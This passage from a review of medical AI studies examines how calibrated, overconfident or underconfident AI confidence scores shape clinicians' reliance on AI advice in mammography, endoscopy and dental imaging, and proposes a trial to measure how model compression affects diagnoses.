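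Without an explanation, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. With the explanation and feedback, about three quarters did. The explanation reduced misuse of the overconfident AI from 41.3% to 31.6%, but disuse rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. People who learned that the confidence was wrong also lost trust in the answers, which were as accurate as before. This suggests that a warning in the manual would not be a good substitute for correcting the scores.

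The participants were not clinicians, and Li and colleagues caution that people may behave more conservatively when the stakes are high. But this experiment is a better guide to calibration than the puzzles, because the overconfident AI's confidence scores were too high by a realistic amount, and a developer could correct that kind of error with temperature scaling.

### When a score is not enough

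Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance.

The result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers chose the images so that three of the six wrong predictions were shown with low uncertainty. They report only the total number of agreements with wrong predictions, so all 12 could have been with those three. In that case, the experts would have rejected every wrong prediction shown with high uncertainty. The study also had no group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores reduced errors.

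The experts then saw which parts of each image had made the model uncertain. This generally raised their confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four responses the expert became more confident in a wrong answer.

AI advice can also change a clinician's confidence. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues studied this in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), with ten radiology residents who had 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. Each resident read mammograms of 223 breasts, graded each breast on the BI-RADS scale from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious of cancer), and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the images again, along with their first answers and an AI's rating of no, low,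 medium or high suspicion.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| Same grade as two expert radiologists | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| Detected breasts that the experts graded 4 or 5 | 72.0% | 82.3% |

Residents became more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57, but changed the grade in only 216. Of those changes, 131 moved the grade closer to the experts' and 80 moved it further away. In 325 readings, residents changed only their confidence rating, and in 271 of these they said they trusted the AI over their own first judgment. The gain in detecting suspicious breasts matters most to patients, but it comes from only about 30 breasts and was judged against the experts' opinion, not a biopsy.

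Without a second reading that omits the AI, we can't tell how much of the extra confidence came from the AI, because looking at an image twice, with one's first answer on the screen, could make anyone surer. In their endoscopy study, Roser and colleagues randomised whether the viewing with AI came first or second. Endoscopists who watched the videos first without AI and then with it became more confident. Those who watched first with AI and then without it became less confident, although their accuracy did not fall. Familiarity with the videos therefore can't explain the whole effect.

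Extra confidence is harmless if it goes mainly to right answers, but in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of early tooth decay, AI support raised readers' confidence in right and wrong answers alike. With that support, dental students and general dentists showed less difference in confidence between the two, while dental radiologists kept a clearer difference. Clinicians' own calibration also seems to affect how well they use AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), radiologists whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from AI than others who were equally accurate without AI. This association doesn't prove that training people to judge their own certainty would help.

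Clinicians can ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice. In the endoscopy study, they kept their wrong answer in 154 of the 240 cases where they started out wrong and got correct advice. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, tested over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. AI advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. An underconfident device could make this worse, so developers shouldn't treat underconfidence as a safe error.

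### Full-precision and compressed models

None of these experiments compared clinicians using a full-precision model with clinicians using its compressed version, so the effect of compression on their diagnoses has to be estimated from separate tests of models and of people. In the worked example of a release test for mammogram models, 32 of 400 lesions moved across the biopsy threshold. If clinicians followed the changed result about a quarter of the time, as they followed wrong advice in the larynx and endoscopy studies, their decision would change for about eight of the 400 lesions, or 2%.

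The true figure could be higher, because compression may change the model's advice on the images where clinicians rely on it most. Labels flip most easily when a model's margin is small, and those images may be hard for people too. Clinicians are also most easily influenced when they are unsure. The residents changed their grade in 27.0% of the readings they had rated 2 for confidence, but in only 3.6% of those they had rated 5.

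A trial could directly measure how compressing the model affects clinicians' decisions. Because so few decisions would change, a random set of images would need to be very large. Researchers could instead run the full-precision and compressed models on a large collection and pick the images whose label flipped or whose confidence changed a lot, mixed with others that hardly changed. Each clinician would read every selected image three times, some weeks apart and in random order, once with the full-precision output, once with the compressed output and once without AI. Comparing the compressed-model readings with the unaided ones would show whether the compressed model still helps, and comparing the two assisted readings would show how much of the help compression removes.
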